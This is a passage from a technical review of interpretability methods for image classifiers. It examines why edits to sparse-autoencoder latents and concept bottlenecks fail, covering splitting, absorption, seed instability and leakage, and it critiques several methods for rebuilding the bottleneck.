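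Images that moderately activate a latent can reveal a second meaning, such as dogs for the "snow" neuron. For an edit to a single image, the most relevant examples are those that activate the latent about as strongly as that image does.

For an in-network edit, changing the latent in both directions also helps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows why in a toy model whose true features the researchers knew. They matched latents to features by absolute cosine similarity, and one latent pointed in the opposite direction to its feature. Raising it pushed the output into a range that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero, although the latent did matter. An edit that seems to do nothing in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the latent has no effect.

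With a linear head, editing a latent in both directions shows no more than editing it in one, because by the flip rule equal increases and decreases have equal and opposite effects on the margin. Changing the picture is a better test in this case. *LINE* (2026), a method for naming neurons in vision models, used a generative model to remove only the named object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation to near zero.

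Someone checking a "bird" latent could remove the bird in the same way. If the latent stayed active, it would be responding to the branches. This test does not catch names that are too broad, because a latent that responds only to pets but is named "animal" would also switch off when a dog is removed from the picture. The generative model may also change other parts of the scene.

When a latent's name seems too broad, it is worth trying to rename it with a richer vocabulary, which separated Rao and colleagues' two "bridges" latents. *LINE* uses a language model to refine its names over several rounds, and it chose "hen" for a neuron that older methods had called "chicken". When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced their list of 1,197 concepts with 20,000 common English words, the number of different names rose from 1,153 to 5,596, and the average number of latents per name fell from about 57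 to about 12.

A second naming method can help identify which names need checking. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions based on top images were generally better when the steering description of the same latent was similar. They tested each description by generating pictures from it and checking whether they activated the latent. Steering descriptions alone did worse on this test than image-based ones, so they are more useful for flagging doubtful names than for replacing them.

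Written names improve with better evidence, but they remain less informative than the images they are based on. In *From Activation to Intervention*, an evaluator using descriptions of 200 latents from NABirds was 62.9% accurate when the descriptions were written from top images alone, and 67.3% accurate when they were written from top and low-activation images. Adding reconstructions left accuracy about the same, at 67.1%. When the evaluator was given all those images instead of a description, its accuracy was 72.9%. For fine-grained concepts, an editing tool should therefore show example images next to each name.

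## Edits that fail because a concept is split, mixed or carried elsewhere

An edit can fail even when the latent's name is accurate. In the sparrow example, zeroing "beach" corrected the prediction because that latent supplied all 0.60 of the beach evidence for Waterbird. The same evidence could instead be split between two latents, named "beach" and "shore", that supply 0.30 each.

| Edit | Waterbird | Landbird | Prediction |
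|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.30 | Waterbird |
| Zero "beach" | 0.35 | 0.30 | Waterbird |
| Zero "shore" | 0.35 | 0.30 | Waterbird |
| Zero both | 0.05 | 0.30 | Landbird |

Zeroing either of the two beach latents alone removes 86% of the margin and leaves the prediction wrong. A person who stopped there might conclude that the beach did not contribute to the mistake. If ten latents supplied 0.06 each, the person would have to find and zero six of them to correct the prediction.

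### Concepts split between latents

In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder has several specific latents where a smaller one had a single general latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letter of a word as the concept. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had two latents, one for lower-case l and one for capital L.

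*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as the division of a parent latent, with activation $z$ and decoder direction $d$, into children that all keep the direction $d$. Each child takes over the parent's activation on its own share of the inputs. Only one child is active on any input, and it adds exactly what the parent would have added. A per-image edit should therefore work about as well as before, but a model-wide edit may not. For example, if one latent covers sandy beaches and another covers pebble beaches, zeroing the first for every image leaves the pebble-beach latent active.

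"Beach" and "shore" are a different case because both are active on the same photograph. Chanin and colleagues' test for splitting would probably miss them. The test trains a classifier to detect the concept from the best $k$ latents, then adds another latent. If the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by more than 0.03, the extra latent counts as part of a split. For the letter L, a second latent clearly raised F1, while for N it made little difference. Two latents that fire on the same photographs detect the concept equally well, so the second adds almost nothing to F1, however much it adds to the class score. Checking which latents tend to be active together is a better way to find such pairs.

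Applying the F1 test to a vision model requires images with concept labels. Klotz and colleagues had such labels and found that several latents matched a concept better than a single latent did, which suggests that vision models have the same problem.

### Specific latents that absorb general ones

In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that contain the feature, because a more specific latent encodes it there instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. One feature was present in 25% of inputs, and another was present in 5%, always with the first. The autoencoder learned a latent for the first feature that did not activate when the second was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the feature it seemed to represent. The decoder direction of the second feature's latent combined both features.

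The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present with strength 1. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent with a direction of length 1 along their sum needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favours the single latent, which hides the general feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise shows that absorption in a hierarchy of this kind lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

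In Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for "starts with S" that worked well on most words but did not fire on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it supplied a similar amount of the concept.

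An image classifier might have latents for "water" and "lagoon". Every lagoon contains water, so "lagoon" could absorb "water". The "water" latent would then already be zero on a photograph of a lagoon, so neither zeroing it there nor editing it model-wide would change the photograph's scores. Zeroing "lagoon" would remove the water evidence, along with everything else that latent contributes.

When a concept is plainly in the picture but missing from the list of active latents, another latent may have absorbed it, or the vision model may have failed to detect it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to distinguish the two with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect the concept in the original activations. Absorption is likely if the probe responds strongly, the concept's own latent does not, and another active latent's direction aligns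 with the probe.

Chanin and colleagues found that zeroing the "short" latent affected Gemma's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the part of the latent's decoder direction that pointed along the probe and zeroed the latent again, the effect largely disappeared, so that part was responsible. This check works only for in-network edits. In a bottleneck model, the head does not use decoder directions, and its weight for "lagoon" reflects everything that lagoon pictures had in common during training.

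Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. The average rate reached about 35% in some, and it rose with wider dictionaries and stronger sparsity. These rates probably understate the problem, because they counted a miss as absorption only if the concept's main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had by far the largest effect. But their tests on trained models covered only first-letter spelling, which may not resemble visual concepts.

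The evidence from vision is less direct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examined groups of general and specific latents in CLIP and DINOv2. In many of these groups, the general latent's activation fell as the specific latents' activations rose. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would competition between latents in an autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number active.

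Two studies of generated images suggest that a concept can be split across latents. *SAEmnesia* (2025) found that an image generator's best latent for a concept such as "rabbits" covered only part of the object and was active only intermittently during generation. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) edited microscope images of tumours. Changing a single latent often caused unrelated changes or visible artifacts, while moving the whole set of latents towards a typical example gave more coherent tissue. *SCALE* gives no figures for this comparison, and an unrealistic image is a different failure from an unchanged class prediction.

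### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

How a concept divides between latents also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in the small language model Pythia 160M and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

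Even with nine autoencoders trained separately for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents had good descriptions, so a latent that is easy to describe may still be missing from another autoencoder.

Instability varies a great deal. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, the type that DN-CBM uses. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. It also used a single training run to predict fairly well which latents would be stable. If this method carries over to vision, it could help someone decide which names are worth checking.

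Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, ran a comparable test on a vision model. They trained pairs of autoencoders on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits and matched the decoder directions within each pair. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.80 in their Pythia experiment. When both autoencoders started from the same directions, the average in the rabbit experiment rose to 0.93.

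They used this to explain the apparent success of "archetypal" autoencoders, which build each decoder direction from a fixed set of typical activations. Two such autoencoders ended up similar largely because they started identical. One class of images is a narrow basis for a general claim about vision, but Li's experiments on DINOv2 and SigLIP also found many latents whose effects did not transfer to another seed.

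In Flovik's experiments with SALVE, by contrast, ten autoencoders trained on the same ResNet-18 learned different sets of latents, but suppressing the main latent for "church" in each one produced almost the same decline in accuracy. The results probably differ from Li's because of how the latents were chosen. Flovik identified the strongest latent for the class separately in each autoencoder, and the model had only ten very different classes, whereas Li paired randomly chosen latents by direction. An edit may therefore still work after retraining if a person can find the new latent that plays the same role, even though the old latent has no exact copy.

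If an edit to one latent fails, repeating it with a second autoencoder can help locate the cause. If the edit works there, that suggests the first autoencoder divided the concept awkwardly. If it fails in both, it is more likely that the vision model itself does not keep the concept separate.

### Latents that serve several classes or meanings

The penalty that explains absorption also explains why a latent may combine two concepts. If gulls and open water nearly always appear together in the training images, one latent for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this argument for factors that often occur together and notes that a single latent can often be broken down into several more basic ones. Chanin and colleagues cite a language-model latent for "Einstein" that another autoencoder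 divided into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If DN-CBM's "gull" latent does respond partly to water, the frequent pairing of gulls and water in the training images could be the reason.

A latent can also have one clear meaning but play different roles in different classes. Flovik's "tower" latent mattered for petrol pumps but hardly for churches. It had the opposite effect on chain saws, where suppressing it slightly raised accuracy and strengthening it slightly lowered accuracy. Flovik concludes that the classifier had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws.

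However, Flovik made these edits to the classifier's weights and not to the latent. Let $v_{ki}$ be the weight that connects the $i$-th number in the activation vector to class $k$, and let $d_{ji}$ be the $i$-th component of latent $j$'s decoder direction. Suppressing latent $j$ with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$v'_{ki} = v_{ki} \cdot \max\big(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|d_{ji}|\big)$$

The factor is the same for every class, so the edit has the same effect as shrinking the $i$-th activation on every image, including images without a tower. It also weakens any other latent that uses the same activations. The chain saws may have gained because the edit weakened something else that had misled the classifier. Flovik used the activation-shifting version only to suppress whole classes, not on the tower latent.

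Flovik's latents are also only partly comparable to those in DN-CBM because Flovik's encoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative and are seldom exactly zero. The "tower" latent could therefore affect a chain-saw image's classification in either direction, whereas a ReLU latent at zero would have no effect.

In a linear bottleneck, zeroing "tower" would lower the church score by the same amount however much other evidence there was for a church. That evidence could still keep church as the prediction if it gave church a large enough lead. If "tower" had a negative weight for chain saws, zeroing it would also raise the chain saw score.

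Classes share latents more often as they become more alike. When Flovik repeated the analysis on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one latent was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the main latent for aquarium fish reduced accuracy on that class, but strong suppression affected other classes more than it had in the ten-class model.

When a latent mixes concepts, editing it can correct the prediction for one image but cause errors on others. One way to check for this is to collect images that activate the "beach" latent but show no beach, then zero the latent. If their scores change, the classifier is using the latent for something other than beaches. It also helps to break down the errors by class, because an average over all classes could hide damage to a single class, such as petrol pumps.

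*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) applies a similar test to language models. The test is based on SHIFT, a method in which a person removes a classifier's bias by zeroing latents. It trains a probe for each class, then zeroes the set of latents most relevant to one class. If the latents separate the classes cleanly, that class's probe becomes less accurate and the other probes are unaffected.

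A larger dictionary may separate the meanings of a mixed latent, for example by dividing "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank", but it may also increase splitting and absorption. Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting dictionary size or sparsity alone can solve the problem.

Huang and colleagues' score for labelled bottlenecks combines a measure of mixing, called coherence, with a measure of splitting, called coverage. They divided the filters of a convolutional network into 16 groups. Coherence is high if the filters in a group favour the same concept, and coverage is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept belong to one group. The table shows their results on the bird photographs. The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

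| Model | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Supplying true concept values helped the concept embedding model least, which fits its low coverage. But it helped the standard bottleneck slightly more than it helped Huang and colleagues' model, even though the standard bottleneck's groups were the most mixed. The standard bottleneck also started from a lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. With one training run per model, this is weak evidence that scattered concepts respond less to edits, and little support for the idea that mixed concepts do.

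### Class information carried by other concepts

In the remaining kind of failure, a person removes the right concept, but the classifier still gets the same information from elsewhere. This is a form of leakage. De Santis and colleagues, citing *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), note that the classifier can quickly learn to use such hidden class information.

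*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy, which is how much better a model classifies from its own predicted concepts than the best possible classifier could from the true ones. If there is a surplus, the predicted values must contain extra information. Nobody can calculate this surplus for sparse-autoencoder latents because they have no true values. A test with meaningless names is an alternative.

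De Santis and colleagues ran such a test on the bird photographs by replacing every concept name in their model, M-CBM, with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". A multimodal language model then marked which images showed each phrase. They withheld the example images that normally accompany each name, because these would have revealed the original concept. They then trained the concept layer and the head on these labels as usual.

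Accuracy was higher with the real names than with the random ones when three to five concepts accounted for 95% of a class score, but similar when ten or more did.

"Bird pizza" can be useful because its labels are not random. The language model presumably applied the label to images that look alike in some way, and the concept layer learned to score that likeness. With enough of these scores, the head can recover the original features. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that about half as many concepts as features can be enough, and their bird model had slightly more than half, with 278 concepts for 512 features.

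De Santis and colleagues ran the same test on VLG-CBM, an earlier bottleneck that assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. Even with random words, VLG-CBM nearly matched the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. A concept labelled as present only in pictures of one species is almost a label for that species. When they searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random words. Limiting each decision to a few concepts therefore doesn't prevent random words from giving high accuracy if the concept labels already contain the class.

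DN-CBM's accuracy does not depend on its concept names, but the random-word test is still relevant to it. The test shows that a head with many concepts can use class information from concepts whose names would give a person no reason to check them. Someone could zero "beach", "shore" and "sand" and still leave the background evidence in dozens of small contributions from concepts with unrelated names.

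To test whether other latents also carry information about the beach, a person can zero every latent whose name relates to it, then compare the class scores of similar birds with and without a beach behind them. If the scores still differ, the head is getting the information from other latents. Training a probe to detect beaches from the remaining latents gives weaker evidence, because the probe may find information that the head does not use.

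Leakage also affects how accuracy changes over a series of edits. Galliamov and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, one group at a time. Accuracy rose steadily in bottlenecks trained to limit leakage, but dipped partway through in ordinary joint bottlenecks. Models restricted to on/off concept values started much lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but eventually reached high accuracy. A test that stops after two or three edits could therefore rank these models differently from one that continues to the end.

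Some researchers think leakage does not deserve its bad reputation. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several models designed to allow leakage, including concept embedding models, respond to corrections as well as or better than models with very little leakage. The paper's two conditions for this are that an edit does not destroy the leaked information and that the information about each concept stays in a well-defined place. Huang and colleagues' bird results are less favourable to concept embedding models, but they compared those models with a different kind of bottleneck.

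Zeroing one latent in a linear bottleneck meets the first condition because it leaves the other latents unchanged. The second condition is harder to meet because other latents may also carry evidence of the beach. In that case, the edit does little harm but fails to remove the remaining evidence.

### What a failed edit can prove

An unchanged prediction is weak evidence about any of these causes, because the margin may have been too wide for the edit to overcome, as it probably was in most of Sharma's aircraft tests. The change in the margin is better evidence. In the split example, zeroing "beach" reduced the margin from 0.35 to 0.05. If Waterbird had started 3 points ahead, the same edit would have removed only a tenth of the margin, even though the latent mattered just as much.

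With a linear head, the effects of zeroing several latents add up, but the effects of edits inside the network may not. Suppose a later unit switches on if either of two latents is active. When both are active, removing one has no effect on that unit, but removing both switches it off. The model could therefore rely completely on the pair even if removing each latent separately has no effect.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model whose units each detect a combination of two features. Removing any one of these units hardly changed the cross-entropy loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. Two quite different arrangements could explain this, and editing one unit at a time cannot distinguish them.

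In the first layer, the units were mostly copies. Four patterns reproduced 95% of the layer's effect, and a single unit could stand in for each pattern. In layers 9 and 10, reproducing 95% of the effect took about 256 patterns, and no single unit closely matched any of the important ones. If sparse latents behave the same way, a person could remove copies as a group after finding them, but no single latent would represent a concept spread thinly over many units well.

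Group edits need controls, since zeroing enough latents will eventually break any prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) is a good example, again with language models. It compared each group with random groups of the same size that were active about as often and as strongly. On one task, zeroing nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing random groups left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and autoencoders, zeroing the selected groups reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than the average for the random groups. These results show that the groups mattered, but some of the nine latents may have been unnecessary.

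Editing the beach out of the photograph checks whether the latent is named correctly and also indicates how much the beach affected the class scores in total. The table combines these checks for a person who has tried to correct a prediction by setting the "beach" latent to zero.

| What the tester sees | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The margin narrows, and zeroing related latents as well changes the prediction | The concept is split |
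| "Beach" is already at zero, but a probe detects a beach and another active latent aligns with the probe | Another latent has absorbed it |
| The edit also changes scores on images without a beach | The latent is mixed, or its name is wrong |
| Zeroing all the related latents has little effect, but removing the beach from the picture has a large one | Other latents carry the evidence |
| The margin narrows, but even removing the beach from the picture leaves the prediction unchanged | The margin is wide, or the beach was not the main cause |

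A photograph can fit more than one row. The fourth row is the hardest to establish because it depends on having found all the related latents. A person who searches by name will miss any beach latent with an unrelated name, and the result will look the same as leakage. Ranking the active latents by how well their decoder directions align with a beach probe would catch some of the missed latents, but it requires collecting labelled photographs of beaches.

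## Rebuilding the bottleneck so that edits work

When a latent is misnamed, split or missing, a person can search for a better edit or rebuild the bottleneck so that later edits are easier to get right. Five recent methods rebuild it using supervision, meaning outside information about what the concepts should be. De Santis and colleagues build a new set of concepts from the latents of a finished autoencoder, as does *Concepts from Representations*. Kulkarni and colleagues replace some of the latents. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) supervise the autoencoder during training.

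| Work | What a person edits afterwards | Outside information | Edits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | A new layer of concept scores | Machine labels for about 1,000 images per concept | One skin-lesion image |
| *Concepts from Representations* | The weights of phrases in a sum | Phrases that language models write and rate | None |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | The better latents, plus new trained units | A list of wanted concepts, scored by CLIP | Generated text and images |
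| Ding and colleagues | Scores for chosen concepts | Labels and outlines for each concept | Misclassified faces |
| Stępień and colleagues | Latents assigned to classes | Class labels | Erasing whole classes |

None of the five compares people's corrections before and after the change, so the case for each method rests mostly on how it works and on indirect measurements.

### Labelling the concepts and training a new layer

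De Santis and colleagues treat a latent's name as a hypothesis, and their model, M-CBM, does not depend on the latent matching that name. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of a trained image classifier. Before discarding latents that rarely or never fire, they check that the classifier's loss barely changes without them.

GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, names each remaining latent. It receives ten images that strongly activate the latent, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that leave it at zero. Half of the inactive images are random and half closely resemble the active ones, which discourages overly broad names. The prompt also forbids class names, so the model cannot use "harbor" as a concept for recognising harbors. De Santis and colleagues merge latents with nearly identical names, but their threshold is so strict that "beach" and "shore" would probably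 stay separate.

GPT-4.1 next labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. About half of these images activate the latent strongly, and the rest do not activate it. Finally, De Santis and colleagues train one linear layer to predict these labels from the classifier's features, and a sparse head to predict the class from that layer's outputs.

A person edits the new layer, and the latents play no further part. Suppose a latent named "gull" also fires on open water. GPT-4.1 should label a photograph of an empty sea as having no gull, so the new "gull" unit learns to output a low value for it. Labels also make the values easier to interpret, because the new layer outputs a probability for each concept. A person could therefore use Shin and colleagues' uncertainty ranking, which does not work on latents, and could measure concept accuracy before making any edits.

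All of this depends on the quality of the labels. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human annotations for 293 bird attributes, and the two agreed 69.5% of the time. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time, instead of 25 in a grid, raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Each human annotation came from a single non-expert worker, so some of the disagreements are probably human errors.

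GPT-4.1 also receives, as a reference, the 25 images that most strongly activate the latent. If the latent mixes two concepts, these images will show both. De Santis and colleagues simulated this by replacing five of the 25 with images of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the target attribute as present in 23.2% of images that had only the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the target. The difference could be chance, but the test had only about 300 images of the other attribute, so the true effect could be as large as 8 percentage points. The labels seem to follow the latent's name more than the images that activate it, which is what someone editing by name would want.

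Given two test images of birds, one labelled as showing a concept and one labelled as lacking it, the new layer scored the first higher about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 81% of the time for skin lesions, and 67% of the time for the worst tenth of lesion concepts. GPT-4.1 labelled the test images too, so these figures measure how well the layer reproduces GPT-4.1's labels.

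Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14, or roughly $44 in total for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Naming and labelling all 8,192 of DN-CBM's latents at the same rates would cost about $1,300. With an open model, InternVL3.5, many latents got similar, generic names, so merging left only 1,768 ImageNet concepts, and accuracy with about five concepts per decision fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

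The table compares M-CBM with other bottlenecks when about five concepts account for 95% of a class score. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model. This version of VLG-CBM searches for every concept in every image, which removes the leakage in the original.

| Bottleneck | Vision model used for birds | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | ResNet-18 trained on birds | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
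| VLG-CBM | The same | 69.12% | 64.55% | Too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | The same | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

M-CBM has a very large lead over DN-CBM, but the two use different vision models. M-CBM's ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so its features probably group images by species, and a few concepts can be enough to identify the class. DN-CBM's CLIP model learned from general images and captions. *Concepts from Representations* reports that a linear classifier on CLIP ResNet-50 reaches 72.1% on the same birds, so CLIP's features contain most of the necessary information, but that classifier can use every feature at once. VLG-CBM is the fairer comparison because it uses the same vision model as M-CBM, and it trails M-CBM by less than five points on birds.

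Higher accuracy with few concepts should make the model easier to edit, because a person has fewer concepts to check and each has a large effect on the margin. But the only published edit to M-CBM is the skin-lesion correction. Edits could also make predictions worse. This happened when Skirzyński and colleagues supplied the true concept values to a bottleneck trained on labels from CLIP, and M-CBM's labels are also machine-generated. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the layer learned a concept as intended or through something that accompanies it. If nearly every photograph of a gull also shows water, the "gull" unit may respond to water.

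### Rewriting CLIP's features as a sum of phrases

PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, uses a sparse autoencoder only to find candidate concepts. One language model describes the 20 images that most strongly activate each latent, and another turns the descriptions into ten short phrases. The second model also rates each phrase from 1 to 10, and the method keeps those that score above 6.

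An algorithm then picks phrases one at a time. It always adds the phrase whose CLIP text vector most improves the reconstruction of a sample of image vectors, and it rejects any phrase whose vector is an exact combination of those already chosen. To classify an image, the model approximates the image vector as a weighted sum of the chosen text vectors, discards the remainder and applies a linear classifier. If $z_j$ is the weight of phrase $j$, $t_j$ its text vector and $v_k$ the classifier's vector for class $k$, the class score is

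$$s_k = \beta_k + \sum_j z_j\,(v_k \cdot t_j)$$

The phrases now define the concepts, so nobody has to guess a name for a direction. The flip rule still applies, with $v_k \cdot t_j$ as the head's weight.

The researchers argue that concepts must be independent for interventions to work, and criticise earlier bottlenecks for not guaranteeing this. Their algorithm guarantees only linear independence, a weak condition that the vectors for "beach" and "shore" could meet even with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Setting "beach" to zero would then leave "shore" in the sum, pointing in almost the same direction.

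Overlapping vectors also make the weights unstable. Suppose both vectors have length 1, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to "beach" and lies in the plane of the two. Then $t_{\text{shore}} \approx 0.9\,t_{\text{beach}} + 0.44\,u$. Two image vectors that differ only slightly can receive quite different weights:

| Image vector | Weight of "beach" | Weight of "shore" |
|---|---|---|
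| $t_{\text{beach}} + 0.1\,u$ | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| $t_{\text{beach}} - 0.1\,u$ | 1.21 | −0.23 |

A person who saw −0.23 for "shore" could not sensibly read it as the amount of shore in the picture. They might think that raising it to zero would remove shore, but it would add shore to the sum.

The sum is also not very sparse. The appendix describes a search for the number of nonzero weights that starts at 650. The main experiments use 768-dimensional CLIP vectors, so at most 768 phrases can be linearly independent. Each image therefore uses at least 650 of at most 768 phrases, about twenty times the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

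This also explains much of the method's high accuracy. It averages 86.97% across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With 768 independent phrases, the sum could reproduce any image vector exactly, and the bottleneck would be the same linear classifier in different coordinates. Accuracy on three datasets nearly levelled off at 300 phrases, so the list could be shorter, though it would still be long to read.

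The rating step can also make a background cue harder to remove. The language model is prompted to give low scores to shortcuts such as unrelated backgrounds, so "beach" might never reach the list. But the remaining phrases still reconstruct nearly all of the image vector, including whatever it encodes about the beach. That information would be spread over the weights of phrases about plumage and beaks, leaving no "beach" concept to switch off.

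The researchers did not test edits. In their user study, 39 volunteers rated explanations for correct predictions, and on average preferred them to explanations from an earlier bottleneck whose concepts a language model had written. The volunteers did not have to find the wrong concept behind a wrong prediction, which is a harder task.

### Replacing weak latents

Kulkarni and colleagues keep most of the autoencoder's structure in CB-SAE. They add up each latent's interpretability and steerability scores and delete the latents with the lowest totals, which leaves 30,000 of the original 65,536. These are the same scores they used to find that a latent's name often doesn't match its effect. They then add about 2,200 trained units, one for each concept that a user wants but the remaining latents lack.

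A smaller CLIP model provides the training signal by scoring how well each image matches each wanted concept. The new units are trained to match these scores, to restore the reconstruction quality lost through the deletions, and to still match the scores when the reconstructed vector is fed back into the encoder. The third aim is meant to make the units steerable, because it requires each unit's decoder direction to add something that the encoder maps back to the same concept.

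Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability over the original autoencoder. The steerability figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. For one of the three systems they tested, the two steerability scores rose by about 7% each, but the paper gives their average as 14%. Using 7% instead lowers the overall steerability gain to about 12%.

The breakdown for LLaVA shows where the gains come from.

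| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New trained units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Retained and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement in the averages comes from deleting the worst latents. The deletions did not make any retained latent easier to steer, and they were chosen using the same kinds of scores that the evaluation reports. The new units match their names better than the retained latents do, but they are slightly harder to steer. Raising the unit for "trees" made LLaVA answer "trees", but raising the one for "canine" made it answer "computer".

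The deletions could still help someone reading a list of names, but they could also remove evidence that a classifier needs. Kulkarni and colleagues zeroed latents one at a time and found that those with low interpretability mattered more to the reconstruction than those with high interpretability. The new units have to make up for the information lost in the deletions as well as represent their own concepts. A unit for "mansion" might therefore carry unrelated information that the deleted latents supplied, which would be a new source of leakage.

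The strongest argument for adding units is that an autoencoder may lack the concept a person needs. Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many concepts on several lists were the best name for at least one latent.

| Concept list | Size | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (common objects, parts and textures) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| Phrases written for ImageNet classes | 4,729 | 72.8% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
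| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

These percentages are rough. Many common English words describe nothing visible, and a word can go unassigned because a synonym fits the same latent slightly better. But every latent gets a name, however poor the match, so some of the covered concepts probably have no good latent. The 72.8% is the most informative figure, because the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet images and these phrases describe ImageNet classes. Even with 65,536 latents, more than a quarter of the phrases were not the best match for any latent.

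Adding units could give DN-CBM the wing-colour and beak-shape concepts it lacks. But CLIP would have to recognise wing colours well enough to supply the scores. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the new units only on generated text and images. A classifier would also need a new head to use the added units.

### Choosing the concepts before training

Concept-SAE starts with a list of concepts chosen by the user. For each training image, a vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model outlines where it is. Ding and colleagues then train an encoder that takes the activations of one layer of a vision model and predicts a score between 0 and 1 and an outline for each concept. A decoder reconstructs the activations from these predictions. They then freeze the encoder and decoder and train 36 free units, which work like ordinary latents, to reconstruct whatever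 the chosen concepts leave out.

The outlines are meant to stop a concept from carrying information about the rest of the picture. Ding and colleagues tested this on CelebA photographs, using only concepts that describe faces, and divided the reconstruction error in the background by the error on the face. A ratio above 1 means the concepts reconstruct the face better than the background. The ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47 in three early layers of a ResNet-18, and about 1.0 for a concept embedding model trained only on presence labels. This is useful evidence against background leakage, but they did not test deeper layers, where information from different parts of the image mixes.

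Ding and colleagues tested edits on photographs that a vision model had classified as the wrong gender. They set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 if the photograph showed a man and to 0 if it showed a woman. They then decoded the edited scores, substituted the result for the layer's original output and ran the remaining layers. They report that these edits corrected errors in both models they tried, a vision transformer and a ResNet. Edits to deeper layers worked better in the vision transformer, while edits to both early and deep layers gave strong corrections in the ResNet.

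The concepts have clear names, and editing each one has the effect its name implies. But the experiment is circular, because the true class determined the direction of every edit. For example, one edit gave a clean-shaven man a beard score of 1, which contradicts the picture. Like Knab and colleagues' test on videos, the experiment included only misclassified examples, so it doesn't measure how often edits make correct predictions wrong.

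A better test would use a rule that ignores gender, such as setting "beard" to 1 only when a beard is visible, and apply it to both correct and incorrect predictions. It would also need an unedited reconstruction for comparison.

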